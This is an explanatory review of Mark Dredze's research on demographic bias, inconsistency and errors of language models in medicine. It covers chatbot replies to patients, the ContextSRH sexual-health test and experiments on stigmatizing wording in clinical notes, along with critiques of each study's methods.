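# Mark Dredze's research on bias and reliability of language models in medicine

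## Dredze's research on medical language models and its background

Mark Dredze is a professor of computer science at Johns Hopkins University, where he joined the faculty in 2009. He works on natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with human language, and much of his work applies it to medicine and public health. In October 2025, the Johns Hopkins Data Science and AI Institute (2025) announced that he would be its first director. He started on November 1, according to Baltimore Fishbowl's *Computer scientist Mark Dredze named inaugural director*. In a social media profile, Dredze (2025) also lists part-time work at Bloomberg, the financial data and news company.

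Dredze's health research began with social media. According to Baltimore Fishbowl, he led a team in 2011 that showed how Twitter posts could help forecast the spread of seasonal flu, and his work in 2018 showed how foreign actors were exploiting the American debate over vaccines. More recently, he has turned to language models. He works with students and medical colleagues to promote the models' use in medicine and to test whether they are suitable.

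### Language models and their failures in medicine

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce or classify text. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until it is good at predicting the next word in a passage. This step does not check whether sentences are true. Companies then train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, producing chatbots such as ChatGPT.

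Dredze and his coauthors study two medical uses of language models. One is answering patients' questions, either directly or by drafting a reply that a clinician edits. The other is reading clinical notes, which clinicians write about patients in the medical record. A model can identify a diagnosis or a housing problem in a note, or recommend treatment based on the note.

In both uses, models can show demographic bias, a systematic difference in their answers, decisions or error rates between groups defined by traits such as sex, age or race. Models learn from human writing and can pick up its prejudices. ContextSRH, a project in this line of research, tests for such differences in health answers, and a separate experiment tests whether judgmental wording in a patient's record changes a model's decisions. Models can also be inconsistent. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random,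 and a small change in a question changes the probabilities, so a patient who asks twice may get different advice. Models also make factual errors, which are hard to spot in long, fluent answers whose advice often holds only under certain conditions. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by splitting answers into separate claims and checking each one.

A knowledgeable reader can find a factual error in a single answer, but has to compare several answers to find bias or inconsistency. A panel of doctors can therefore rate each of a chatbot's replies highly without learning whether the chatbot is biased or inconsistent.

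### The 2023 comparison with physicians

Such a panel supplied the early evidence in the chatbots' favor. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) examined whether ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could help answer patients' electronic messages. Their paper, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* with Dredze among its eleven authors. They were responding to a workload problem, since the pandemic had brought a 1.6-fold increase in these messages and each one added 2.3 minutes of work in the health record.

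The team could not give ChatGPT real hospital messages because the service did not comply with US health privacy law. They instead used r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members, where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators verify health professionals' credentials. They drew 195 questions at random from October 2022, each with a physician's answer, and in December asked ChatGPT each question in a new session. Three licensed health professionals from a group of five then read each question with both answers, which were in random order and without phrases that would identify the chatbot. They chose the better answer and rated both for quality of information and empathy on five-point scales.

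The raters preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. Their ratings were as lopsided:

| | Chatbot | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 211 | 52 |
| Average quality score (1 to 5) | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Answers of good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Answers of less than acceptable quality | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Average empathy score (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Empathetic or very empathetic answers | 45.1% | 4.6% |

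Ayers and colleagues conceded that raters may have mistaken the greater length of the chatbot's answers for empathy. They checked this by looking at only the longer physician answers. The chatbot's share of preferences fell to 71.4% where the physician had written more than the median, and to 62.0% for the longest quarter of physician answers. This offers limited reassurance, because even the longest physician answers were mostly compared with much longer chatbot answers. The longest quarter of physician answers started at about 62 words, while three quarters of the chatbot's answers had 168 words or more.

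A more serious gap is that nobody checked the answers separately for mistakes or invented facts; raters considered accuracy only as part of their overall judgment of quality. In one of the paper's examples, someone who had hit their head on a metal bar while running asked whether to see a doctor. All three raters preferred the chatbot's answer, even though they gave the physician's answer a higher average score for information quality, 4.67 against 4.33. The chatbot scored higher on empathy, 4.67 against 2.33. The raters were also coauthors of the study, and nobody had validated the two scales beforehand. ChatGPT answered each question only once, and the study did not vary who was asking, so the results can't show whether its answers are consistent or whether it treats people equally.

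The physicians were also answering as volunteers on Reddit, who have never met the patient, cannot open the chart and owe no follow-up. Clinic messages are often about refills, appointments or the patient's own test results, which the forum questions did not represent. In *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter to the journal, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) added that the physicians wrote in the style of a social network while the chatbot used its standard manner. The ratings might have been closer if the researchers had told ChatGPT to write like a Reddit user. Vannacci and colleagues also objected that imitating empathy is different from feeling it, though they agreed that chatbots could help clinicians write replies. Their point about style bears on what the comparison measured, but their point about empathy does not affect the ratings, because the raters were scoring text. The journal's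 November 2023 issue carried another critical exchange under the same title, with a letter from Cadiente, Chen and Pilkington (2023) and a reply from Ayers, Dredze and Smith (2023).

The paper proposed that chatbots draft replies for clinicians to edit, and that randomized trials test whether this left anyone better off. Dredze went further in UC San Diego's *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*. He suggested that the technology could train doctors to communicate better and "eliminate health disparities suffered by minority populations who often seek healthcare via messaging", although the study had not measured disparities.

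### Drafted replies in real clinics

The study used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations out of date. Hospitals have since put drafting tools into clinicians' inboxes, where researchers can observe them in use.

The results are less favorable than those of the Reddit comparison. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a *JAMA Network Open* study of 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University Irving Medical Center, from March 2023 to May 2025. The center introduced a drafting tool from Epic, a maker of health record software, in December 2024. Adoption was associated with an 8.6% increase in the time patients waited for a reply, but when clinicians used a draft, the wait was 29.5% shorter. Clinicians chose which drafts to use and may well have used them for easier messages, so the second figure probably overstates the tool's benefit. The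 overall share of replies sent after hours did not change significantly, though drafts were associated with fewer evening replies to daytime questions about test results and more after-hours replies to messages that arrived late. The study did not measure accuracy or safety.

Earlier work suggests that a tool that speeds up some replies may still slow the work overall, because unused drafts take time to read. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* followed 75 health professionals at a New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. The system wrote one for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply, which left clinicians with more to read. Turnaround still improved by 6.76%. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied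 a hospital in a non-English-speaking country. Clinicians there started from the draft 58% of the time and wrote faster when they kept a good part of it, but they spent longer before acting on a message, which cancelled the time saved.

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) examined the flaws in the drafts themselves. They had 146,000 pairs of patient messages and clinician replies from a rural health system. The health system did not permit live use, so the researchers compared models' drafts with replies that clinicians had written without seeing the drafts, using a sample of real messages and a set of partly synthetic ones. A second model, trained for the purpose, searched the draft for content matching each sentence of the clinician's reply. This gave the proportion of the draft that the clinician could keep and the proportion of the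 clinician's reply that the draft already contained. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either proportion is low.

The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with guidance on what clinicians' replies usually contain, scored 0.26 on the partly synthetic messages. The authors interpret this as about 26% less editing. When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24, so much of the editing would come from differences between clinicians rather than mistakes. The method may also overstate the editing needed, because a busy clinician can accept a sound draft that differs from what they would have written.

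Some of the differences do look like clinical weaknesses. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%, while small models without special guidance did so in 2% and 5% of their drafts. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of the clinicians' replies. In an example from Dartmouth's announcement of the research, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that the drug might call for some change in diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Dartmouth also warned that editing drafts may take physicians longer than writing from scratch. That is plausible, but the researchers counted edits and did not measure how long physicians took.

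Editing matters for safety as well as for time, because it relies on clinicians to catch errors in the drafts, and they may miss them. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians worked through 18 patient messages with drafts attached, some of them faulty. On average, they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician dealt with every error, and 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. A simulation with 20 physicians is a small basis for a general rate, but it is enough to show that doctors' ability to catch these errors needs testing.

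### The argument for pursuing equity

*Using large language models to promote health equity* (Pierson, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023), later published in *NEJM AI*, gives a fuller defense of Dredze's hope that chatbots might reduce health disparities. Dredze and his fourteen coauthors accept that language models can entrench bias and that researchers should measure it, but they object that the research stops there. They argue that researchers choose which problem to work on before they choose how to build or correct a model, and that making a tool for the already powerful somewhat fairer does little for anyone else. They conclude that researchers who care about equity should look from the start for uses that help underserved patients.

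To show the imbalance, the researchers collected 27,019 papers on language models from January 2018 to October 2023 and found 2,016 that mentioned words such as "fairness", "bias" or "disparities". Three of them read the titles and abstracts of a random 100 of these. At least one reader judged 40 to be about equity, and only 6 of those 40 (15%) concerned an opportunity to promote it. The direction of the imbalance is believable, but the sample is small and covers language models in general, not medicine. The search terms also skew the result, because a paper on "bias" is likely to be about harm, while a team that built a useful translation tool for migrant patients might use none of the search terms.

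Pierson and colleagues propose three uses for language models. Models could detect human prejudice in medical writing. For instance, doctors describe Black patients as "difficult" more often than white patients, and a model that considers context can find subtler cases than a search for particular words. Models could also extract structured data from free text, such as patients' housing and insurance status from clinical notes or participants' demographics from trial reports, which researchers now do largely by hand. Finally, models could clearly answer questions from people who cannot easily see a doctor, in those people's own language.

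Using a biased model to look for bias is awkward. The paper argues that models have already proved useful for diagnosis despite their biases, and cites work on stigmatizing language in medical records that Dredze coauthored. That seems right as long as people check a sample of the model's labels.

Answering patients' questions is harder to defend on the same grounds, because the people with the most to gain have no doctor to edit the draft. Pierson and colleagues say that models should supplement efforts to widen access to care, not displace them, and that research must reduce the models' errors. They doubt that markets will adequately reward tools for underserved patients, so they want governments to encourage their development through research grants and public purchasing. They argue that some of that money should go to testing medical chatbots on real questions from underserved patients,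 in several languages, and to checking that the answers do not stereotype the people who ask.

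## Testing whether health answers favor some groups of patients

People who ask a chatbot about their health often leave out their age, sex and location, even when the right answer depends on them. "Which is the best birth control method for me?" has different answers for a woman of 20, a woman of 45 and a man. If the chatbot replies without asking for details, its answer may suit some people and mislead others. In *Evaluating Biases in Context-Dependent Sexual and Reproductive Health Questions* (2024), Levy, Sanchez Karver and colleagues, with Dredze as senior author, tested which groups such answers suit.

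Most tests for demographic bias change a patient's race or sex in a case where neither should matter, and count a change in the model's answer as a fault. Levy and colleagues instead chose questions whose answer should depend on the patient's demographic group, to look for default answers that fit one group and leave out what another needs to know.

### How the test works

The researchers chose sexual and reproductive health because stigma gives people a reason to ask a chatbot in private, and because the answers vary with anatomy, stage of life and state law. They collected more than 1,000 questions from two American advice sites, Columbia University's Go Ask Alice and one run by Planned Parenthood, a nonprofit reproductive health provider. They kept the 187 questions whose answers depended on who was asking and named the set ContextSRH. The answers to 64 of these depend on sex, 106 on age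 and 55 on location, and some depend on more than one.

The researchers first asked a model each question with no added context. They then asked it again for each group, adding a sentence such as "I am 40 years old" at the end. The groups were female and male, ten ages from 10 to 70, and six states. Wyoming, Idaho and South Dakota were the most conservative states in a ranking based on surveys, and Massachusetts, Vermont and Hawaii were the most liberal. A question that depended on age therefore produced eleven answers. The main models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and Meta's LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3, with random word choice turned off.

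To compare the answers, the researchers converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The program they used, Sentence-BERT, gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how alike the texts are:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

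Here a and b are the two lists, a · b multiplies the numbers in the same positions and adds the products, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

Levy and colleagues averaged how similar each group's answers were to the originals over all the relevant questions. They also calculated "percent win", the share of questions on which a group's answer was the closest to the original. Finally, people read the original answers and marked the groups for which each was correct.

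### Which groups the answers suited

In one example, someone asks why their yeast infection keeps coming back. When the question didn't mention sex, the answer described vaginal itching and discharge, much like the answer for a woman, so a man asking it would have read about symptoms he could not have. When the question said the patient was male, the answer said that the problem affects both sexes and described infections of the penis and foreskin.

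GPT-3.5's answers to the 64 questions that depend on sex leaned the same way, with the female version closest to the original on 39 (60.9%) and the male version on 25 (39.1%). That split is weak evidence by itself, since 64 coin tosses would be at least as uneven about one time in ten. The paper's statistical test, which also considers the size of the difference on each question, showed a significant difference for GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-3 but not for LLaMA-2.

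Human judges found GPT-3.5's original answers correct for women in 98.4% of cases and for men in 83.9%. LLaMA-2's answers were correct in 93.5% of cases for women and 82.2% for men, even though the similarity scores showed no significant difference. LLaMA-3, the newest of the three, had the widest gap, at 95.3% for women and 75.0% for men.

On age, the original answers were closest to those for people between 18 and 30. GPT-3.5's results were:

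| Age given | Average similarity to the original | Percent win | Original answer judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 3.8% | 53.8% |
| 15 | 0.84 | 4.7% | 88.7% |
| 18 | 0.92 | 20.7% | 96.2% |
| 21 | 0.91 | 12.3% | 97.2% |
| 25 | 0.91 | 15.1% | 97.2% |
| 30 | 0.91 | 16.0% | 97.2% |
| 40 | 0.90 | 12.3% | 95.3% |
| 50 | 0.86 | 6.6% | 75.4% |
| 60 | 0.83 | 3.8% | 68.9% |
| 70 | 0.82 | 5.7% | 67.0% |

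The steepest fall among adults comes between 40 and 50, around menopause. When the researchers added an older age to questions about pregnancy, the models' answers mentioned less frequent ovulation and lower egg quality. A 45-year-old woman would want to know this even if she hadn't given her age.

The pattern for location was weaker. The answer for Massachusetts was closest to the original on 33% to 40% of questions, depending on the model, compared with about 17% if all six states had equal shares. But average similarity barely differed between states, and the judges found GPT-3.5's original answers correct slightly more often for Wyoming (87.0%) than for Massachusetts (85.2%). Levy and colleagues suggest that the models' information on abortion and birth control is politically moderate, like Massachusetts law. A simpler explanation may be that Massachusetts appears more often in training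 text because it has far more people than the other five states.

### Where the measures can mislead

Measuring how similar two answers are does not show whether either is correct. Two answers about abortion can match almost word for word but differ in the one sentence that gives the legal rule. Some differences are also appropriate, since an answer written for a ten-year-old should differ from the original. The study also did not measure how much an irrelevant extra sentence would have changed the answers, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with age, sex or state.

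Percent win can also make small differences look large, because the closest group wins the question however narrow its lead. Between the ages of 18 and 40, GPT-3.5's average similarity ranged only from 0.90 to 0.92, but the shares of wins ranged from 12.3% to 20.7%. The shares also depend on which groups are included. Four of the ten ages fall between 18 and 30, where they compete for the same questions.

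Human judges can correct for some of this, but Levy and colleagues had trouble finding suitable ones. Some of the healthcare workers they hired through Prolific, an online recruitment service, shared the biases under study. For example, some did not associate pregnancy with people over 40. For the questions on sex, the researchers first asked each worker whether a question was relevant to one sex or both, and dropped workers who gave answers such as that only women get yeast infections. This screening is medically sound, but it makes the results depend on the researchers' own view of which sexes each question applies to.

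For age and location, two members of the team judged the answers themselves, and a group counted only if both had marked it. Their agreement on age was low. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was between 0.37 and 0.53 for age, compared with 0.64 to 0.78 for location. The team attributed this to the number of age groups and the unclear boundaries between them. The fall after 40 is large enough to hold despite some disagreement, but differences of a few points between neighboring ages mean little.

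### Equal shares or complete answers

Levy and colleagues expect an unbiased model to give every group an equal share of wins. That may be the wrong standard when most people asking a question belong to one group. If nine in ten people who ask about recurring yeast infections are women, a model that wrote for men half the time would score better on percent win but serve more people badly. The human judgments avoid this problem because one answer can be correct for both sexes.

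A sensible default also depends on who uses the chatbot. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) gives an example from Myna Bolo, a chatbot designed for women in India who have not reached menopause. A user wrote "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" and the chatbot treated 48 as a number of hours. The grading scheme treated 48 as the user's age and required an explanation of the years before menopause, so it marked the answer wrong.

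The proposed remedy is an answer that covers every relevant group. The main argument for it is privacy, since someone asking about abortion or a sexually transmitted infection may not want to give their age, sex or state, and a complete answer means they don't have to. This works well for differences between the sexes, where a few extra sentences would have helped the man with the yeast infection. It works less well when the answer depends on the laws of fifty states, and it cannot cover everything in a person's medical history. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real conversations in four countries of the Global South, a model judging the answers first gave four of them high safety scores, then gave them the lowest possible score once it had each user's health profile. Where a missing detail could make advice dangerous, asking for it seems better than trying to cover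 every case, as long as the user can decline.

Levy and colleagues recommend that models use current outside sources for state law rather than rely on what they learned in training. When asked whether someone can get an IUD, a contraceptive device placed in the uterus, without a parent's permission, models answered that minors in the United States do not need permission, although the rules differ by state. The researchers judged answers by the laws in force at the end of 2023 and warn that later changes could alter their results.

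### Earlier work on unequal performance

Dredze's group was studying differences between demographic groups before chatbots came into wide use. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) examined simple statistical classifiers that predict from people's tweets whether they have depression. It used two standard datasets, one of 950 Twitter users and one of 2,800. Half the users in each had written publicly that they had a diagnosis of depression, and the other half served as controls.

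The researchers scored the classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of two numbers: the share of flagged users who were in the depressed group, and the share of the depressed group that the classifier flagged. On the smaller dataset, F1 was 0.77 for White women and 0.41 for women of color. On the larger one, women of color had the best score, 0.91, and men of color the worst, 0.45. This reversal suggests that the results depend heavily on which few minority users a dataset happens to include. The training portion of the smaller dataset had no Hispanic men.

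Training on equal numbers of people from each group helped only partly, and errors remained more common for people of color. In the larger dataset, balancing the data raised the score for men of color only from 0.45 to 0.48 and lowered every other group's by 0.09 to 0.15, so the gap narrowed mainly because the classifier got worse for everyone else. The disparity may persist partly because signs of depression differ between groups. Earlier research had found that depressed users say "I" and "we" more often, but Aguirre and colleagues found no such difference among people of color in the smaller dataset or men of color in the larger one.

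One weakness is that the datasets did not record race, so the team inferred it from the tweets with a program that was right about 82% of the time. They kept only users classified with at least 95% confidence, which reduces the errors but favors people whose writing fits the patterns the program uses to identify their group. They recommend that researchers report performance for each group and collect more representative data.

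Prompts often include a few worked examples to show a language model what to do. In *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2023) tested how the choice of these examples affects fairness, using tasks outside medicine. They had 12 models predict a person's occupation from a biography, the mood of a tweet, and whether a post was offensive. The prompts contained either no examples or ten, which the team chose in five different ways. They measured fairness by the largest gap between groups in recall, the share of true cases that a model finds.

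Adding ten random examples improved performance about 70% of the time and made fairness worse about 60% of the time. On the task with offensive posts, GPT-3.5's F1 rose from 61.3 to 69.1 out of 100, while its fairness score fell from 85.6 to 80.5. Choosing examples about the same demographic group as the case in question was among the least successful methods. Choosing examples with similar meanings did best on average, though no method was consistently best.

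The model UL2 reached a perfect fairness score of 100 on the same task with an F1 of 44.4, slightly worse than random guessing. Equal results can mean that a model performs equally badly for every group, so a test for bias also has to measure how good the answers are. Because a few examples in the prompt can change fairness, a hospital that rewrites its prompt should run the test again.

### Evidence from newer models

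Independent researchers have since tested newer models, mostly by stating the patient's identity and checking whether it changes a decision that should stay the same. Their results give some evidence about whether newer models treat patients equally, but can't show whether default answers still suit young women best.

The clearest sign of a problem comes from emergency triage, where patients are sorted by urgency. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 pairs of cases from the records of a Boston emergency department. The cases in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and an invented first name. Five models rated each case on the five-level scale that American hospitals commonly use, and the two ratings differed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model.

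Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating most often, but almost equally in both directions, so a high rate of change does not by itself mean that a model favors one sex. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man, and Google's Gemini-3-Flash did so 1.34 times as often. Random variation would not favor men so consistently. Removing name, age and gender from the cases cut Gemini's rate of change from 11.7% to 0.5%, about what repeating the same prompt produces. Its ratings agreed with those of hospital staff nearly as well as before. But age often matters in an emergency, so a hospital would need to check what is lost by hiding it.

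Six months later, the same researchers found little bias in a different task. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models short invented cases of patients in pain, varied the patients' race and sex, and compared each version with the one for a White man. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Changing the patient's identity altered the answers more often than repeating the same question did, but by a median of only half a percentage point. The choice of model mattered far more. On one set of cases, the White man received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model. The study provides stronger evidence against bias in pain ratings than in opioid treatment, where the estimates are too imprecise to exclude modest differences.

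The correction matters because a study with hundreds of comparisons will find some differences by chance. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) reports 216 comparisons between racial groups using GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ten were significant at the usual 5% threshold, where chance alone would produce about eleven, but the researchers concluded that the models were biased. They made no correction because they wanted to avoid missing real differences, and they accept that they may have overestimated the bias.

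A small study can also miss a real difference between groups. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested the health service that OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. They found no significant effect of race or sex in 960 responses to 60 vignettes. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients. With so few errors to compare, the true difference could be anywhere from about 8 percentage points in Black patients' favor to 14 points against them.

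## Testing whether judgmental wording in medical records changes a model's decisions

A test that swaps a patient's race or sex cannot detect bias that comes from the rest of the record. Researchers call wording that doubts, blames or demeans a patient stigmatizing language, such as writing that he "claims" to avoid alcohol rather than that he "reports" avoiding it. A model that recommends treatment from clinical notes may recommend different care because of this wording. Dredze and his medical colleagues at Johns Hopkins first trained programs to find stigmatizing language, and later tested whether it changes what models recommend.

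### Finding stigmatizing language in notes

In *Characterization of Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records*, Harrigian, Zirikly and colleagues (2023) searched two collections of medical notes for 89 keywords, mostly from earlier studies, such as "insists", "refuses" and "noncompliant". One collection held 128,343 progress notes by Johns Hopkins physicians in five specialties, and the other held 331,794 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital.

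A keyword alone proves little, because most of these words also have innocent uses. The team therefore trained classifiers to judge each match from the keyword and up to ten words on either side. They divided the task into three:

| Type of language | What it implies | Judgmental example | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility and obstinacy | The patient is untruthful or stubborn | "claims to see a therapist" | "test claims submitted to insurance" |
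| Compliance | The patient does not follow medical advice | "mother declines vaccines" | "reports excellent adherence" |
| Descriptors | The patient behaves badly or is not being open | "unfortunately a poor historian" | "his mother is the primary historian" |

A clinician and two research assistants labeled 5,201 matches from Johns Hopkins and 5,043 from Boston. They agreed least often about credibility, which takes the most interpretation.

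The best classifiers used BERT, a small language model from 2018. The researchers scored them by F1, averaged over the categories in each task. On the Johns Hopkins notes, the version of BERT trained on clinical text scored 0.89 for credibility, 0.85 for compliance and 0.93 for descriptors. Choosing the most common label for each keyword scored 0.67, 0.68 and 0.82, so the surrounding words helped considerably. They helped much less with descriptors in the Boston notes, where the score rose from 0.83 to 0.86. A version of BERT trained on general text did about as well as the clinical one. Harrigian and colleagues suggest that understanding social bias may matter more for this task than knowing medical jargon.

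The classifiers did worse when trained on one hospital's notes and tested on the other's. For language about credibility, the classifier trained at Johns Hopkins scored 0.70 on the Boston notes, while one trained in Boston scored 0.78. Some of its errors came from notes about intensive care patients. These patients are often too ill to speak, and the judgmental word described a relative instead. A hospital that adopts such a classifier would need to test it on its own notes.

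The researchers also tested whether clinicians use these words differently for different groups of patients, by trying to predict each patient's race and sex from BERT's embedding of the keyword in context. After they replaced gendered words such as "he" and "wife", these predictions were better than predictions based on the keyword, specialty and label in only one case. So "claims" seems to insinuate much the same thing regardless of the patient's race or sex, but the test could not show whether clinicians use it more often about some groups.

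Spotting judgmental wording differs from spotting insults because slurs and sexist remarks usually refer to the group they target, while judgmental notes use ordinary words and need not mention a group. Harrigian and colleagues compare these notes to microaggressions, slights that the speaker may not notice. Clinicians also cannot leave the subject out, because the next doctor needs to know, for example, that a patient has stopped taking a drug. The remedy is usually to phrase the fact differently.

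### How often it appears, and about whom

In *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022) found stigmatizing language in 2.5% of 48,651 hospital admission notes. The rate was 0.67 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients, a relative increase of about 27%. *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools* (2025) reports that, in intensive care records, the rate of stigmatizing labels was 1.16 times as high for Black patients and 2.46 times as high for patients with government insurance.

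The overall rate of stigmatizing language depends heavily on the definition. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found it in 42.8% to 59.1% of notes, varying by note type. Himmelstein and colleagues' word list includes "failure", which appeared 25,899 times in their notes, presumably often in phrases such as "heart failure". Their 2.5% rate must therefore come from a narrower count than the full list.

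Newer language models can also look for this wording, but they need careful setup. Researchers at George Mason University found that accuracy varied substantially with model size, the prompt, the type of note and the amount of randomness in the model's word choice, according to the university's *Can AI help make medical records less biased?* (2026).

### The effect on human readers

The main evidence that judgmental wording affects care comes from an experiment by Anna Goddu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins. They randomly assigned medical students and residents to read either a neutral or a judgmental note about the same invented patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. Those who read the neutral note viewed him more positively and chose more aggressive treatment for his pain, according to PSNet's *Do words matter?*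 (2018).

According to Physician's Weekly, 413 trainees took part, a response rate of 54%. Residents' average attitude score was 18.7 after the stigmatizing note and 23.0 after the neutral one, according to HCPLive's *Stigmatizing language in medical records affects future treatment*. Students' attitudes were more positive than residents'. Because the notes were randomly assigned, there is strong evidence that the note caused the difference, but the study covered only one invented patient and no fully trained physicians.

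*Deadly Stigma*, a 2026 working paper, compares real patients just above and just below the cutoff for obesity. Their health is much the same, but their medical records prominently display different weight categories. The paper reports that patients just above the cutoff received less diagnostic effort, were more likely to die in the hospital, and had more stigmatizing language in their notes. The label may have led to both the wording and the worse care, so this does not show that the wording itself did harm.

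### How the 2026 experiment works

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that stigmatizing language in notes affected a model that predicted patients' deaths. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes the treatments that current chatbots recommend. Dredze is one of the paper's eight authors. Two others, Mary Catherine Beach and Somnath Saha, worked on the 2018 experiment and designed the new vignettes.

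The vignettes cover four conditions that often attract stigma. Clinicians may suspect patients with sickle cell disease of seeking drugs, and may blame patients for obesity or for cirrhosis, liver scarring often linked to alcohol. Fibromyalgia causes widespread pain but does not show up on laboratory tests, so clinicians may doubt that it is real.

For each condition, the experts wrote a neutral note and up to 21 stigmatizing replacements for parts of it, seven each expressing doubt, blame or contempt (which the paper calls "maligning"). In one replacement expressing doubt, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'" Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same.

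The researchers made 15 versions of each note. One was neutral, nine contained 1, 4 or 7 phrases of a single type, and five contained a random mixture of 1, 4, 7, 14 or all 21 phrases. They varied the patient's name, age, gender and race to produce 128 variants of each version. All the sickle cell patients were Black, so for them the researchers varied sexual orientation instead of race by changing the patient's partner. Each model therefore answered 15 × 128 = 1,920 queries per condition.

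The model had to choose one of four treatments, which the researchers listed in random order. For sickle cell disease the options were:

| Treatment | Score |
|---|---|
| Ketorolac, 60 mg into a muscle (not an opioid) | 0 |
| Morphine, 4 mg into a vein | 50 |
| Hydromorphone, 1 mg into a vein (a stronger opioid) | 50 |
| Hydromorphone, 4 mg into a vein | 100 |

The two middle options get the same score because the researchers meant them to be clinically equivalent. In the other three conditions, the top option combines the two middle ones. For knee pain in a patient with obesity, for example, the top option is both an MRI scan and a referral to a surgeon. The researchers measure how much a model's average score changes from the neutral note to the stigmatizing one. If a model always chose morphine after the neutral note but switched to ketorolac half the time after the stigmatizing one, its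 average score would fall from 50 to 25.

The models also completed a ten-item questionnaire designed to measure clinicians' attitudes. Its items cover how much the reader likes and respects the patient, whether the patient was frustrating to care for, and how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort, ignore medical advice, abuse drugs or manipulate staff. Each item has a five-point scale, and a higher total means a more positive attitude.

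### What the models did

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5. All nine tended to recommend less intensive care when given stigmatizing notes. A single stigmatizing phrase produced a statistically significant change, and scores kept falling as the number of phrases rose to seven.

The effect on treatment was uneven, and some models' decisions barely changed for some conditions. Attitude scores, by contrast, fell sharply for every model and every condition. The two measures also differed in what affected them most:

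| | Treatment score | Attitude score |
|---|---|---|
| Most damaging type of wording | Doubt | Blame |
| Most affected condition | Fibromyalgia | Sickle cell disease |
| Most affected models | Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Least affected model | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

Treatment decisions changed least for sickle cell disease, even though attitudes worsened most for that condition. Huang and colleagues suggest that standard protocols for treating sickle cell pain limit how much decisions can change, while fibromyalgia has few objective findings to counter doubts expressed in a note. Both explanations are plausible, but with only one vignette per condition, the difference could also come from the particular case or the options offered.

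The researchers conclude that even a model that recommends fair treatment has a damaged internal representation of the patient. The questionnaire can't establish that, because it records only the model's answers. Some items also cover things that the stigmatizing note states. A reader who learns that a patient "frequently overuses oxycodone" should expect more drug misuse than a reader who isn't told this, whatever either feels about the patient.

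### Wording compared with demographics

Wording had a much larger effect on both treatment and attitudes than any demographic trait. This fits the small effects of race and sex that Young and Matthews found in their pain cases. The comparison is uneven, though, because changing a patient's race alters very little text, while the stigmatizing versions alter up to 21 passages. Huang and colleagues also go too far in concluding that the main source of disparities is moving from overt prejudice to wording, because Young and Matthews's triage study from the same year found models that gave women less urgent ratings than men with identical symptoms.

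The finding shows that the usual tests can miss a source of bias. If clinicians write more judgmental notes about Black patients, a model that ignores race completely can still recommend less care for them. Hiding names and demographic details would not prevent this, because the judgmental wording would remain.

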